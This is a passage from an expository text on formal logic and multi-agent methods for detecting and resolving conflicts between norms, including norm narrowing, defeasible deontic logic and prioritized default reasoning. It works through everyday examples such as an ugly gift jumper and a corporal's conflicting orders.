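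The same procedure works on the gift rules if a remark about fit counts as criticism. "It's fine to say a gift doesn't fit if the giver asks" has two conditions: the remark is about fit, and the giver has asked. If this permission is to prevail over "You shouldn't criticise a gift", negating each condition in turn gives two narrower prohibitions:

- "You shouldn't criticise anything about a gift except its fit."
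- "You shouldn't criticise a gift if the giver hasn't asked."

Together they forbid everything that the original rule forbade, apart from the one remark that the permission allows.

Detecting a conflict does not settle which norm should give way, so Vasconcelos and colleagues leave that to policies that the designer supplies. One policy narrows the norm with the earlier date, which is *lex posterior*. Another narrows the norm whose issuing authority has the lower role, which is *lex superior*. Unless a policy requires the program to narrow the old norm, it narrows the one it is adding. The older norm therefore prevails by default, which is the opposite of what most lawyers would expect.

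Narrowing can also take a lot of computation. Resolving a conflict may replace one norm with several, and the program then has to compare each new version with the remaining norms. If a new norm conflicts with n old ones, each with c limits, there may be c^n versions of it. With ten old norms and four limits each, that is more than a million. Vasconcelos and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice.

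*Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues, 2011) describes a later method that avoids the copies by attaching a list of exceptions to the prohibition. In the paper's example, one agent owes another 2 euros for item 1 and 20 euros for item 10. A new norm then forbids the first agent to pay the second anything. The program accepts the prohibition but lists the two debts as exceptions, and it needs only one pass through the existing norms. The method is simpler partly because its designers decided in advance that obligations prevail over prohibitions, though they point out that a system could make the opposite choice.

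Adding a norm may reduce the scope of older norms, so removing it should restore what they lost. To do this, the 2009 program keeps a history. It returns to the set of norms as it stood before the unwanted norm was added, then adds all the later norms again.

### When the acts have different names

Unification compares expressions, not their meanings, so a program treats "give an opinion of the jumper" and "criticise the jumper" as different actions. It will find no conflict between norms about them unless somebody has specified how the two actions are related. Researchers call this kind of conflict indirect.

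Vasconcelos and colleagues use *domain axioms* to list what an action involves. In their example, a commander must evacuate aid workers from position (40, 50), but the weather is bad and a norm forbids helicopter flights. The two norms mention different actions, but under one axiom, evacuating people involves gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter to the area and lifting the people out. From this the program derives an obligation to fly to (40, 50), which conflicts directly with the ban on flying.

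The program could narrow the ban to let the commander fly to that position. The commander could also ask for help from a partner team whose helicopters are clear of the storm, but that team would need intelligence that another norm forbids the commander to share. The program could narrow this second ban instead, to let the commander share information about (40, 50) with one named contact. Either change makes the norms consistent. The commander has to judge whether flying in a storm is worse than sharing secrets.

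Other systems use an *ontology*, a formal description of the things in a domain and the relations between them. The survey describes the Conflict Checker, a program by Viviane Torres da Silva and Jean Zahn, whose ontology can state that one action is a kind of another or a part of another. A later version can also state that one action is a precondition of another, or that nobody can do both at once. A program could use this last relation to detect Ada's conflict if somebody had entered the fact that the circus and the meeting exclude each other. One version of the Conflict Checker also uses relations between people and organisations to pass norms down, so that a permission addressed to a university reaches its computing institute, then the institute's professors, and finally a professor called John.

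Olson and colleagues observed that a prohibition extends to more specific acts and an obligation to more general ones. An obligation also extends to the parts of an action, since somebody who must bake a cake must also get flour. A prohibition does not, because somebody who may not bake a cake may still buy flour. The definition in the 2009 paper transfers obligations, permissions and prohibitions from an action to its parts. This seems too strong for prohibitions, since the program would report a conflict between a ban on baking and a permission to buy flour.

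A programmer can even create a conflict by the choice of names. In an example by Laurence Cholvy and Frédéric Cuppens, which Santos and colleagues retell, a Christian ought not to kill his neighbour, and a soldier ordered to kill an enemy ought to kill him. The formal version calls both acts "Kill", so a Christian soldier is obliged to kill and obliged not to. These formal norms conflict only because the encoding treats neighbours and enemies alike. Many people would agree that the soldier has a conflict, but whether an enemy counts as a neighbour is a moral and religious question on which Christians have held different views.

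Vasconcelos and colleagues admit that preparing the axioms for a realistic setting is not trivial and takes careful work to gather the knowledge. In the jumper example, an axiom that every opinion of a gift is a criticism would be false. The encoder would have to give the action a slot for the verdict, as in give_opinion(person, gift, verdict), and write an axiom that applies only when the verdict is "unfavourable".

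### Three norms at once

Some conflicts do not show up in any pair. Suppose a family has these three rules for dinner invitations:

- "Bring either wine or flowers."
- "Don't bring wine to someone who has stopped drinking."
- "Don't bring flowers to someone with hay fever."

The host has stopped drinking and has hay fever. A guest can respect the first two rules by bringing flowers, the first and third by bringing wine, and the last two by bringing nothing, but cannot respect all three.

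None of the detection methods in the 2017 survey can find a conflict like this, because they all compare norms two at a time. A program can find it with a single search for a course of action that complies with all the norms. If there is none, the norms conflict. Finding out which norms are responsible takes longer, because the number of possible groups grows very quickly. Twenty norms form 190 pairs but more than a million groups of two or more. The program can reduce the work by sorting the norms by agent, setting and type of action and searching only within each category, but it then misses any conflict between norms in different categories. If it files "bring" and "spend" separately, for example, it would miss a conflict between the dinner rules and a tight budget.

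Everyday morality probably contains many conflicts of this kind, because each rule of thumb excludes a few options and people often have only a few. A method that compares two norms at a time could leave the guest with nothing acceptable to bring, however well it ranks them.

### What the survey found

In a short 2018 version of the survey, Santos and colleagues conclude that no single method is best. A designer has to consider, among other things, how complicated the norms are, which relations between actions matter, how much computing time is available, and whether the method is certain to finish and to find every conflict. These aims compete. For example, Murat Şensoy and colleagues built a system that has a rich language for describing situations and is certain to finish, but in the worst case it would take far too long to be usable.

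The survey also sorts methods of resolving conflicts into two groups. Most methods rank the norms, often by date, authority or specificity, and let the higher-ranked one override the other. The rest change one of the norms, for example by narrowing it. In practice the groups overlap, because a program that narrows norms still needs a basis for choosing which one to narrow.

Santos and colleagues found that the papers they surveyed hardly discussed the moral side of norm conflicts, even though many norms are moral. They thought this gap urgent because of technologies such as driverless cars, and it also bears directly on rules of thumb. The typical examples in this literature are contracts, auctions and military operations, where someone has written the norms for the purpose and the actions already have agreed names.

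*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce 2025), a master's dissertation written in 2020, treats choosing between conflicting norms as a problem of argumentation and of graph colouring, which labels the points of a network so that linked points differ. Olson and colleagues published a calculus in 2024 that comes closer to daily life, with norms about helping to cook.

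### On paper or only in practice?

Some of the surveyed programs check for conflicts before the agents start to act, and others check while the agents are running. Legal philosophers similarly disagree about whether one can find every conflict by reading the norms or whether some conflicts arise only from the facts. Azevedo describes both positions in *Uninormative conflicts in the general theory of normative conflicts*.

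On the first view, held by Riccardo Guastini among others, there are two kinds of conflict. A conflict *in abstracto* arises between norms whose classes of cases overlap by definition, so a reader can find it without knowing any facts. A conflict *in concreto* arises when norms about independent matters happen to apply to the same case. For example, Relac's rules about red lights and military bases are compatible until somebody puts up a traffic light outside a base.

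Critics reply that this makes the consistency of norms depend on events. If two norms are consistent on Monday and inconsistent on Tuesday because of a new traffic light, then a fact about the world has changed a logical relation between two "oughts". Giovanni Battista Ratti offers a way to find all such conflicts in advance, by adding conditions to each norm until both describe the same case. Suppose citizens must pay taxes and the unemployed need not:

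1. If citizens must pay taxes, then citizens who are unemployed must pay taxes.
2. If the unemployed need not pay taxes, then unemployed people who are citizens need not pay taxes.
3. The two results concern the same people and contradict each other.

Step 3 does not depend on finding an actual unemployed citizen. Ratti thinks that those who believe in conflicts *in concreto* confuse the occurrence of a conflict with its discovery.

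A program can detect the conflict even if step 1 is invalid for defeasible rules, where being unemployed may be exactly what defeats the duty to pay. Detection needs only the weaker claim that both rules apply to unemployed citizens, which is true whichever rule prevails.

Ratti seems right about what a reader can discover, and the second of the three tests works similarly. To check whether the limits on X and Y can hold together, the program looks for a possible position, not an actual sensor. Azevedo agrees that conflicts can be detected in the abstract but keeps part of the old distinction, between norms that conflict every time one of them applies and norms that only could conflict.

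This remaining difference is large for rules of thumb, because almost any two of them could conflict in some imaginable case. "Visit your grandmother on Sundays" might conflict with "Stay at home when you're ill" one week and with "Help your friends move house" another. A program that reported every possible conflict would produce a very long list, mostly of cases that nobody will ever face. If it instead reported conflicts only once the facts were known, it would report far fewer, but perhaps too late for anyone to avoid them.

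Azevedo adds a type of conflict that involves only one norm. For example, a doctor must help patients who need urgent care, and two patients have heart attacks at the same moment. The norm is consistent, yet the doctor cannot do everything it requires. Azevedo argues that one can foresee even these conflicts by imagining suitable cases. A program could do something similar by comparing a norm with a copy that names a different patient. It would also need to know that one doctor can't treat both patients at once, which isn't part of the norm.

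The program can also detect the conflict over the ugly jumper in advance, provided the encoder has included the slot for a verdict. Before anyone has bought a jumper, the slot is empty. When the program compares "tell a friend the truth when they ask your opinion" with "don't criticise a gift", it can fill the slot with "unfavourable" and report that the norms would then conflict. Once the friend has given the jumper and asked what the recipient thinks, the program needs one more fact, whether the recipient likes it. If they do, the verdict is "favourable" and there is no conflict. Without the slot, the program would find no conflict before or after the gift, even if the recipient disliked the jumper.

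## How does defeasible deontic logic decide which norm prevails?

Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) works out which obligations and permissions follow from a set of norms in a given case. It leaves the norms as they are, whereas a program that narrows norms settles a conflict by rewriting one of them. Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo and colleagues developed much of DDL for legal reasoning, but it now has other uses. For example, *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses it to encode laws for robots.

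### Facts, rules and superiority

A theory in DDL has three parts, written (F, R, >). F is a set of undisputed facts. R is a set of rules, most of which stand for norms. The superiority relation, >, is a priority ordering on the rules. If r > s, r prevails over s when both apply and their conclusions contradict each other. Whoever writes the theory has to supply this ordering, because the logic does not compute it.

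Facts and rules consist of atoms, the smallest statements that a formal rule uses, such as "the giver asks". The symbol ¬ negates an atom, so "¬asks" means that the giver does not ask. A rule has a name, some conditions, an arrow and a conclusion, and the arrow shows its type:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. "Birthday present → gift" is strict if every birthday present counts as a gift.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) can establish a conclusion but allows exceptions.
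- A defeater (⇝) can stop a contrary conclusion but cannot establish one of its own.

*Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, by Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, uses an example to show why defeaters are useful. Suppose the tax rate in Italy is 30%, and a new provision sets it at 25% for residents of Emilia-Romagna. The atoms "25%" and "30%" are not negations of each other, so a program with only these two rules would apply both rates to a resident of Bologna. Adding a defeater fixes this by blocking the 30% rate for residents of the region, without setting a rate itself.

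Rules for norms also carry a deontic label. The arrow ⇒O introduces an obligation and ⇒P a permission. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, use the example of a customer who places an order:

- order ⇒O pay
- order, creditor ⇒P ¬pay

Anyone who orders something must pay for it, but a customer need not pay if the seller already owes them the same amount. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so it needs no separate label. An obligation can also be a condition of another rule, so one duty can trigger another.

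### The proof condition

Logicians write +∂q for "q is defeasibly provable" and −∂q for "q is defeasibly refuted", which means that the attempt to prove q has demonstrably failed. R[q] is the set of rules whose conclusion is q. A rule is applicable when all its conditions hold, and discarded when at least one of them demonstrably does not. Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, give the standard condition for a defeasible proof. Leaving strict rules aside, +∂q holds when:

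1. ∃r ∈ R[q] such that r is applicable, and
2. ∀s ∈ R[¬q], either s is discarded, or ∃t ∈ R[q] such that t is applicable and t > s.

The conclusion q follows if some applicable rule r supports it and every contrary rule s either does not apply or is weaker than some applicable rule t that supports q. The rule r cannot be a defeater, because it must be able to establish a conclusion, but s and t can be.

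The 2012 paper adapts this condition to norms. Proving an obligation (+∂O) requires r to be an obligation rule, and contrary rules of every kind count against it. Any supporting rule, even a permission, can defeat a contrary obligation rule, but only an obligation rule can defeat a contrary permission or defeater. Proving a permission (+∂P) requires r to be a permission rule, and only contrary obligation rules count against it. Two permissions never conflict, since a person can be free both to do something and not to do it.

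The program treats an unstated fact as false, so if nobody has entered "asks" among the facts, it discards every rule that has "asks" as a condition.

### The ugly jumper in symbols

The three rules of thumb about the ugly jumper can now become a small theory:

- A: asks, unfavourable ⇒O criticise
- B: gift ⇒O ¬criticise
- C: gift, asks ⇒P criticise

A is the norm about telling a friend the truth when one's opinion is unfavourable. B is the ban on criticising gifts, and C is a rough translation of the permission to say that a gift doesn't fit.

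If the only fact is "gift", only B applies, and the recipient must not criticise the jumper. Now the friend asks what they think of it, and they think it ugly. This adds the facts "asks" and "unfavourable", so all three rules apply. With no ranking, the program reaches these results:

- The duty to criticise fails. A supports it, but B opposes it and no supporting rule outranks B.
- The duty not to criticise fails. B supports it, but A and C oppose it and B outranks neither.
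- The explicit permission to criticise fails. C supports it, but B opposes it and no supporting rule outranks B.

So two new facts have cancelled the earlier prohibition without replacing it. Logicians call this reasoning sceptical. When the arguments on both sides are equally strong, or nobody has compared them, a sceptical reasoner accepts neither conclusion. The conflict causes no deontic explosion because the program never accepts both contradictory obligations.

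Next, suppose somebody ranks C above B. The permission to criticise now holds, because C supports it and outranks B, the only rule against it. The duty to criticise also holds, because A supports it and C, an applicable supporting rule, outranks B, the only contrary rule. The duty not to criticise still fails, because B outranks neither A nor C.

If A is ranked above B instead, A defeats B. The duty to criticise then holds because A supports it, and the permission holds because C supports it. Ranking C above B gives the same results. The table adds three more rankings.

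| Ranking | Must criticise | Must not criticise | Explicitly may criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| C > B | Yes | No | Yes |
| A > B | Yes | No | Yes |
| B > A | No | No | No |
| B > A and B > C | No | Yes | No |
| C > B and B > A | Yes | No | Yes |

The prohibition on criticism survives in only one row. Ranking B above A is not enough, because C still opposes the prohibition. Gaps in the ranking therefore favour freedom, since any applicable contrary rule, however trivial, suspends a duty that nobody has ranked above it. With a large set of unranked rules of thumb, a program would often derive no duty either way.

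The superiority relation must not contain a cycle. If A ranked above B and B above A, and C did not apply, each rule would defeat the other and the program would prove both duties. Governatori and colleagues show that this cannot happen when the relation has no cycles and the facts are consistent. For both duties to hold, every applicable rule on one side would need a stronger one on the other side, which would need a stronger one in turn. With a finite set of rules, this is possible only if the relation contains a cycle.

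### Rules that win as a team

The rule that supports a conclusion need not be the rule that defeats its opponents. Suppose a guest at a party has two reasons to leave and two reasons to stay:

- "Leave in time for the last train."
- "Leave when your babysitter has to go home."
- "Stay until the host has cut the cake."
- "Stay if there is washing-up to do."

The guest ranks the train above the cake and the babysitter above the washing-up, but nobody has ranked the train against the washing-up or the babysitter against the cake. Neither reason to leave defeats both reasons to stay, but together they do, so under DDL the guest must leave. Governatori and colleagues describe rules that support the same conclusion as a team that can defeat a team of rules for the opposite conclusion.

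This seems reasonable for the party, because both reasons favour the same act and each reason to stay is weaker than some reason to leave. The jumper case is stranger because the team consists of a permission and an obligation. A creates the duty to criticise, and C removes the only obstacle to it, although nobody has ranked A above B.

The last row of the table gives an even stranger result. A tactful person might think that sparing a friend's feelings matters more than candour, but that a remark about size does no harm, and so rank the rules C > B > A. DDL would then oblige them to criticise the jumper, even though they ranked tact above candour, because C defeats B and leaves A unopposed.

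### One atom for two remarks

Much of the trouble comes from the atom "criticise". The original norm C permits only a remark about fit, but the theory uses the same atom for "It doesn't fit" and "It's ugly". Once C prevails over B, the theory therefore permits the recipient to say either.

The encoder can repair this by giving each remark its own atom:

- A1: asks, ugly ⇒O say_ugly
- B1: gift ⇒O ¬say_ugly
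- B2: gift ⇒O ¬say_small
- C1: gift, asks ⇒P say_small

If C1 > B2, the recipient has explicit permission to say that the jumper is too small, and no duty to say so. A1 and B1 still conflict over whether to call it ugly, and neither duty follows until somebody ranks them. This result fits the wording of the three rules much better.

The new theory also assumes that candour requires the recipient to give an opinion of the jumper's looks but not of its size. If candour requires the recipient's whole opinion, the encoder has to add "A2: asks, small ⇒O say_small". C1 then defeats B2, no other rule opposes A2, and the recipient must mention the size. A permission has again helped to produce a duty, but this is less odd than before, because nothing opposes candour if tact was the only reason to keep quiet about the size and it gives way when the giver asks.

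An encoder could also keep the word "criticise" and add a rule that calling something ugly counts as criticising it. Governatori and Rotolo (2023), in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, call such rules constitutive and write them with the arrow ⇒C. In their version of DDL, a duty to do one act supports a duty to do whatever that act counts as. Suppose the theory contains A1, B and "say_ugly ⇒C criticise", with no ranking. The duty to say that the jumper is ugly then supports a duty to criticise, which conflicts with B, so neither "criticise" nor "¬criticise" is obligatory. But no rule has the conclusion "¬say_ugly", so the duty to call the jumper ugly still holds. Although nobody ranked the two norms, candour prevails over tact, only because of how the encoder described the acts.

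### Permissions as exceptions

A permission is often an exception to a prohibition, and DDL needs a separate kind of rule to express this. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a norm that forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. If the exception were written as the obligation rule "lights, sign ⇒O U-turn" and outranked the prohibition, every driver who saw the sign would have to make a U-turn. The permission rule "lights, sign ⇒P U-turn" lets the driver choose.

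A defeater can also block a ban, as "weekend, emergency ⇝ use_car" blocks a ban on driving on polluted weekends without obliging anyone to drive. In the basic version of the logic, defeaters cannot prove anything, so this one removes the ban but does not prove that driving is permitted. The 2012 paper shows that a small change to the definitions would let defeaters prove permissions.

Researchers call explicit permissions strong. A permission is weak if it holds only because the contrary obligation cannot be proved. If only B and C are present and they are unranked, C stops B from establishing the prohibition, so criticism is weakly permitted. If C ranks above B, criticism is strongly permitted. An exception can therefore suspend a prohibition without having priority over it, but it needs priority to establish a strong permission.

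The distinction matters when another norm depends on it, as in an Italian tax example from Governatori and Mullins with three provisions. Long-term residents must pay tax in Italy on their worldwide income. Citizens of certain treaty countries are exempt if they remain resident there for tax purposes. Anyone exempt for another reason who chooses not to pay in Italy must declare where they pay. The duty to declare applies only to people whose permission not to pay is weak, so a program that treated all permissions alike would apply it to the wrong people.

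### Overridden and violated norms

A norm is violated when someone fails to fulfil a duty it creates. An overridden norm creates no duty in the case at hand, so nobody can violate it there. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives an example with three rules: nobody may have a fence, dog owners must have one, and anyone who has a fence in violation of the prohibition must have a white one. For a dog owner, the second rule overrides the first. A neighbour without a dog who puts up a fence violates the first rule, so that fence must be white.

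DDL can represent both cases, because an obligation to do something does not imply that anyone does it. "O(¬fence)" and the fact "fence" are compatible, and together they are a violation. The operator ⊗ introduces the duty that follows a violation. The rule "⇒O ¬fence ⊗ white_fence" means that everyone must not have a fence, and that anyone who violates this duty must have a white one. The encoder can add "dog ⇒O fence", which requires dog owners to have a fence, and rank it higher. The neighbour who has a fence but no dog must then paint it white. The dog owner can paint theirs green, because the program moves along the chain only if it has proved the earlier duty and the facts violate it.

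Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 has a similar structure. It prohibits credit activities without a licence and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 units for anyone who breaks the prohibition. Governatori and colleagues encode this with two rules:

- ⇒O ¬credit_activity ⊗ civil_penalty
- licence ⇒P credit_activity

The permission ranks above the prohibition. A lender with a licence therefore owes no penalty, and one without a licence does.

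Using ⊗ also affects who counts as having complied. Suppose a contract requires a customer to pay within seven days, or else to add 5% interest, or failing that 10%, and the customer pays late and adds 10%. Under three separate rules, the customer has violated two, but under a single rule with "pay_within_7_days ⊗ pay_5% ⊗ pay_10%", the customer has complied, though less perfectly than by paying on time. The 2012 paper treats the single rule as the better description of the customer's legal position.

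That is sensible for late payment, where the seller has agreed to accept interest instead, but less clearly so for everyday norms. Someone who thinks a rude recipient owes an apology could extend B to "gift ⇒O ¬criticise ⊗ apologise". If B outranks A and C, and the recipient calls the jumper ugly anyway, they must apologise. But the formula also treats insulting a friend and then apologising as a second-best way of complying with the norm. Most people would probably say the apology makes up for some of the harm but the recipient still broke the rule.

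Another awkward result of the extended rule is that a recipient who answers honestly owes no apology when A and B are unranked. The program cannot prove the duty not to criticise, so it cannot prove that anyone has violated it. People caught between two duties often feel they owe something to whoever they disappointed, and the encoder would have to add a separate rule to capture this.

DDL handles conflicts between separate acts differently. In a case that Governatori and Mullins discuss, a company planned to use two ships, *Super Servant 1* and *Super Servant 2*, to carry out two contracts. One ship sank, and the other could not do both jobs. The company dropped one contract, and the court ordered it to pay damages. Governatori and Mullins therefore think that such a conflict should not stop a program from deriving both duties. If each contract has the form "perform ⊗ pay_damages", the company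 must perform both and compensate the customer whose contract it fails to perform.

Ada's conflict has the same structure, so DDL derives both duties unless somebody adds a rule that connects them. With a ⊗ clause in each rule, Ada would also owe something to her son or to the committee. This result is plausible, but it doesn't determine where she should go on Friday.

A related operator, ⊙, lists permissions in order of preference. For example, under the US Copyright Act, a copyright owner can recover actual damages for infringement or choose statutory damages instead. The 2012 paper encodes this as "actual_damages ⊙ statutory_damages". Nobody can violate a permission, so the program moves to the next permission only if it cannot prove the previous one, for example because a stronger obligation opposes it.

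### How long the computation takes

Governatori and colleagues prove that a program can compute all the conclusions of a theory in time proportional to the theory's size. They measure size by counting the rules and every occurrence of a literal, meaning an atom or its negation.

Their algorithm simplifies the theory as it runs. Whenever it settles a conclusion, it deletes that conclusion from the conditions of other rules and removes any rules that can no longer apply. Each deletion leaves less to examine, so the total work cannot grow faster than the size of the theory. Unlike the method of narrowing norms, DDL never creates extra versions of a norm.

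The speed depends partly on a simple language. The version in the 2012 paper has no variables, so a norm about where to deploy a sensor would need a separate atom for each position. Each link in a conclusion is also a single atom or its negation, so an encoder cannot directly write "Bring either wine or flowers" as one obligation. Writing "wine ⊗ flowers" would be wrong because it would treat flowers as compensation for failing to bring wine.

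Determining whether a conclusion would survive new information can be much harder. Di Florio and colleagues give the example of someone with a credit licence, who may lend money unless a ban applies. Insolvency leads to a ban, which outranks the licence. The licence therefore explains why a person may lend, but learning that the person is insolvent would overturn that explanation. Insolvency is a stable explanation of why a person may not lend, because no further fact in the example would restore the permission. Deciding whether an explanation is stable is co-NP-complete, so computer scientists regard the problem as intractable in the worst case.

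### Does an unresolved conflict leave a permission behind?

When two duties block each other, DDL proves neither, so nothing forbids either course. Researchers disagree about whether this leaves the person free to choose, and the answer can affect what else the person must do.

Suppose the recipient of the jumper also follows the rule "If you're allowed to keep quiet about something unpleasant, change the subject." A and B are unranked, so the program cannot prove a duty to criticise. Whether the recipient must change the subject depends on whether failing to prove that duty counts as permission to keep quiet.

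In the 2012 version of DDL, the answer depends on how the encoder words the condition. If the condition is "P(¬criticise)", only an explicit permission satisfies it, so the recipient has no duty to change the subject. If it is "¬O(criticise)", failure to prove the duty to criticise satisfies it, and the duty to change the subject follows. In ordinary English, "you're allowed not to" and "you don't have to" mean nearly the same thing, and few people would choose between them with this difference in mind. The 2012 paper notes that a small revision would let weak permissions satisfy both conditions.

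*Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori, 2024) discusses the *Sea Watch 3*, a charity's ship that rescued migrants in the Mediterranean. Maritime law required it to help nearby vessels in distress, but in 2019 the Italian government banned it from rescuing migrants in waters close to Italy. In Governatori's example, another rule requires any ship that is permitted not to help to alert the authorities and keep clear. So if the conflict between the duty and the ban results in a permission not to help, the ship breaks the law by staying; otherwise, it may stay. An Italian tribunal later held that maritime law prevailed, though scholars of maritime law disagreed about what the ship should have done.

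Governatori and Mullins consider three ways to treat such a conflict: permit both acts, permit neither, or accept that the law has a gap. They reject permitting neither because that would make every course of action illegal, even though real legal systems have principles for resolving conflicts. They reject the gap because a judge has to decide whether the further rule applies. The remaining option is to permit both acts.

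Governatori and Rotolo (2025), in *Deontic Argumentation*, defend the same answer on grounds of fairness. If both duties were in force, the law would punish people whatever they did. If only one were in force, a court would have to choose which one after the event, and the people involved could not have known in advance. So neither duty is in force, and the absence of a duty is a weak permission.

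Governatori proves that several standard ways of evaluating arguments do not support this conclusion. These methods treat each derivation as an argument and each contradiction as an attack. Under *grounded* semantics, a reasoner accepts an argument only if other accepted arguments defend it against every attack. "You must criticise" and "You must not criticise" attack each other, and each also attacks one of the weak permissions. Since all four are attacked, the reasoner has no accepted argument to start from and accepts none of them. Under *stable* semantics, the reasoner considers each consistent way of settling the conflict. One includes the duty to criticise and a permission to do so, and the other includes the duty not to criticise and a permission to refrain. A sceptical reasoner keeps only what both have in common, which includes neither permission.

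The 2025 paper therefore proposes a new semantics, in which the reasoner rejects an argument as soon as another well-supported argument attacks it. Under this semantics, the two duties eliminate each other, and both weak permissions survive. The paper conjectures that this semantics matches DDL, but does not prove it.

But a permission that arises in this way could lead to somebody's punishment. In another version of the *Sea Watch* example, Governatori and Rotolo imagine that it is an offence for an official to force a ship to carry out a rescue it is permitted to refuse. If an unresolved conflict creates that permission, the official is guilty of an offence because two other norms happened to conflict. Governatori and Rotolo argue that such a permission should count except when a punishment depends on it, because criminal courts are supposed to resolve doubts in favour of the accused.

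The same paper gives an example without permissions. Two equally reliable pieces of evidence point to opposite conclusions about whether a defendant was responsible, so the presumption of innocence makes the defendant not guilty. Suppose another rule grants compensation to anyone wrongly accused. A program that treats "not guilty" as settled will award the money, although nobody has shown that the accusation was wrong. Governatori and Rotolo call this ambiguity blocking, because the uncertainty stops at the original conflict. They call it ambiguity propagation when the uncertainty carries over to later conclusions. Their version of DDL allows both and labels each condition with the standard of proof it requires.

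Outside court, the fairness argument supports only part of this. If nobody could have told the recipient whether tact or candour came first, it seems unfair to blame them for either answer. But it doesn't follow that they must change the subject. Whoever made that rule was probably thinking of people who clearly had no duty to speak, and may never have considered someone with two conflicting duties.

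## Does one ordering always give one answer?

In defeasible deontic logic, many cases stay undecided because nobody has ranked some pair of norms. Even if every pair is ranked, two people can agree on the facts, the norms and the ranking, and still reach different conclusions about what somebody must do. This can happen when norms form a chain, in which obeying one norm brings about the condition of another. For example, "Go to your cousin's wedding" and "If you go to a wedding, take a present" form a chain. The norm "Don't buy presents this month" conflicts with the chain as a whole, and a ranking of single norms doesn't show how strong a chain is.

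### Ranking sets of rules

*Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (Alchourrón and Makinson 1981) defines a hierarchy as a set of regulations with a priority ordering, which may be partial. A judge often needs several regulations together to reach a verdict, and so has to compare sets of regulations. Alchourrón and Makinson see no a priori way to turn a ranking of regulations into a ranking of sets. They work on the principle that a set is no more secure than its lowest-ranked members.

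Alchourrón and Makinson call one set of regulations *strictly more exposed* than another if it is not empty and, for every regulation in the other set, it contains one that ranks lower. A set *determines* a verdict if it implies that verdict and every set that implies the opposite is strictly more exposed. A hierarchy *delivers* a verdict if at least one of its sets determines it. They prove that a hierarchy never delivers two contradictory verdicts.

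However, it may yield too little. Suppose a code contains fundamental laws about people under arrest, which contradict each other, and minor laws about pets in public places. In classical logic, the contradiction also implies the negation of each law about pets. Since the laws about arrest rank higher, the code yields none of the laws about pets. Alchourrón and Makinson reply that the judge must first set aside whatever is irrelevant to the case, but the ordering doesn't determine what is irrelevant.

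They also give an abstract example in which a complete ranking fails to choose between two sets. In everyday terms, the rules might be these, from lowest to highest:

- "Feed the cat after supper."
- "Practise the piano after supper."
- "Don't play the piano after supper."

Of the two largest consistent sets, one contains the cat and the piano, and the other contains the cat without the piano. Anyone who takes the ranking seriously would choose the second. But the rule about the cat is the most exposed member of both, so neither set is strictly more exposed than the other.

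In 1989 the computer scientist Gerhard Brewka proposed a method that handles this case. It goes down the ranking from the top and keeps each norm that is consistent with the facts and with the norms already kept. Here it keeps the ban on the piano, drops the practice and keeps the cat. It can also cope with some gaps in the ranking. Suppose your mother wants you to buy cucumbers or spinach, your father wants no cucumbers and your sister wants no spinach. Your mother and sister both rank above your father, but nobody has ranked them against each other. Whichever of them comes first, the method keeps both their wishes, and you buy cucumbers. Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, considers the method extremely successful for norms without conditions, but conditional norms are much harder to handle.

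### The corporal and the heating

The standard example is the "order puzzle", in which Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three officers:

- Captain (rank 1): "In winter, turn on the heating."
- Major (rank 2): "In winter, keep the window shut."
- Colonel (rank 3, the highest): "If the heating is on, open the window."

It is winter, so the captain's and major's orders already apply. The colonel's applies only if the heating is on, so the captain's order, which ranks lowest, can trigger the colonel's, which ranks highest.

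One way to work out the answer is the prioritized default logic of the philosopher John Horty. According to Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, reasons work like defaults, each with a premise and a conclusion. In the basic version the priorities are fixed, though Horty also has one in which people can argue about them. A *scenario* is any set of defaults that a reasoner might rely on. Take the facts together with the conclusions of the defaults in the scenario. A default is then:

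- *triggered* if these statements imply its premise;
- *conflicted* if they imply the negation of its conclusion;
- *defeated* if a triggered default of higher rank has a contrary conclusion;
- *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario S is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it, that is, if S = Binding(S). Horty also requires the reasoning to start from the facts, because otherwise the default "if A, then A" could establish A by itself. A scenario that meets both conditions is *proper*, and a reasoner may accept its conclusions.

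Suppose the corporal relies on the captain's and the major's orders, so the heating is on and the window is shut. The heating triggers the colonel's order. The shut window makes that order conflicted, but it still defeats the major's order because it is triggered, ranks higher and has a contrary conclusion. The major's order is therefore not binding, so the scenario is not stable.

If the corporal relies on the captain and the colonel, all three orders are triggered. The major's order is conflicted and defeated, and the other two are binding, so this scenario is stable. None of the other six possible scenarios is stable. The corporal must therefore turn on the heating and open the window.

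### Greedy, Reduction and Optimization

Other procedures give different answers. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, compare three of them on the corporal's orders.

*Greedy* always applies the highest-ranked norm whose condition already holds, provided that this causes no contradiction:

1. Only the captain's and major's orders apply at first. The major's ranks higher, so the window must be shut.
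2. The captain's order is now the only one available, so the heating must be on.
3. The colonel's order now applies, but it contradicts the result of step 1, so Greedy leaves it out.

The result is heating on and window shut.

*Reduction* starts with a guess at the result. It takes every norm whose condition would hold if the guess were right, removes the condition, and runs Greedy on these simplified norms. The guess is acceptable only if Greedy returns it unchanged:

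1. Guess that the heating is on and the window is open. All three orders then apply, and without their conditions they read "heating on" (1), "window shut" (2) and "window open" (3).
2. Greedy takes "window open" first, rejects "window shut" and adds "heating on". This confirms the guess.
3. Guess instead that the heating is on and the window is shut. The same three orders apply and Greedy again opens the window, so this guess fails.

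The result is heating on and window open, as in Horty's logic.

*Optimization* first decides which norms to keep. It goes down the ranking and keeps each norm unless the kept norms would together produce a contradiction:

1. It keeps the colonel's order, which requires nothing while the heating is off.
2. It keeps the major's order, which requires a shut window.
3. It drops the captain's order, because turning on the heating would bring in the colonel's order and contradict the major's.

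Greedy then runs on the two remaining orders. The result is just a shut window, with no duty to turn the heating on.

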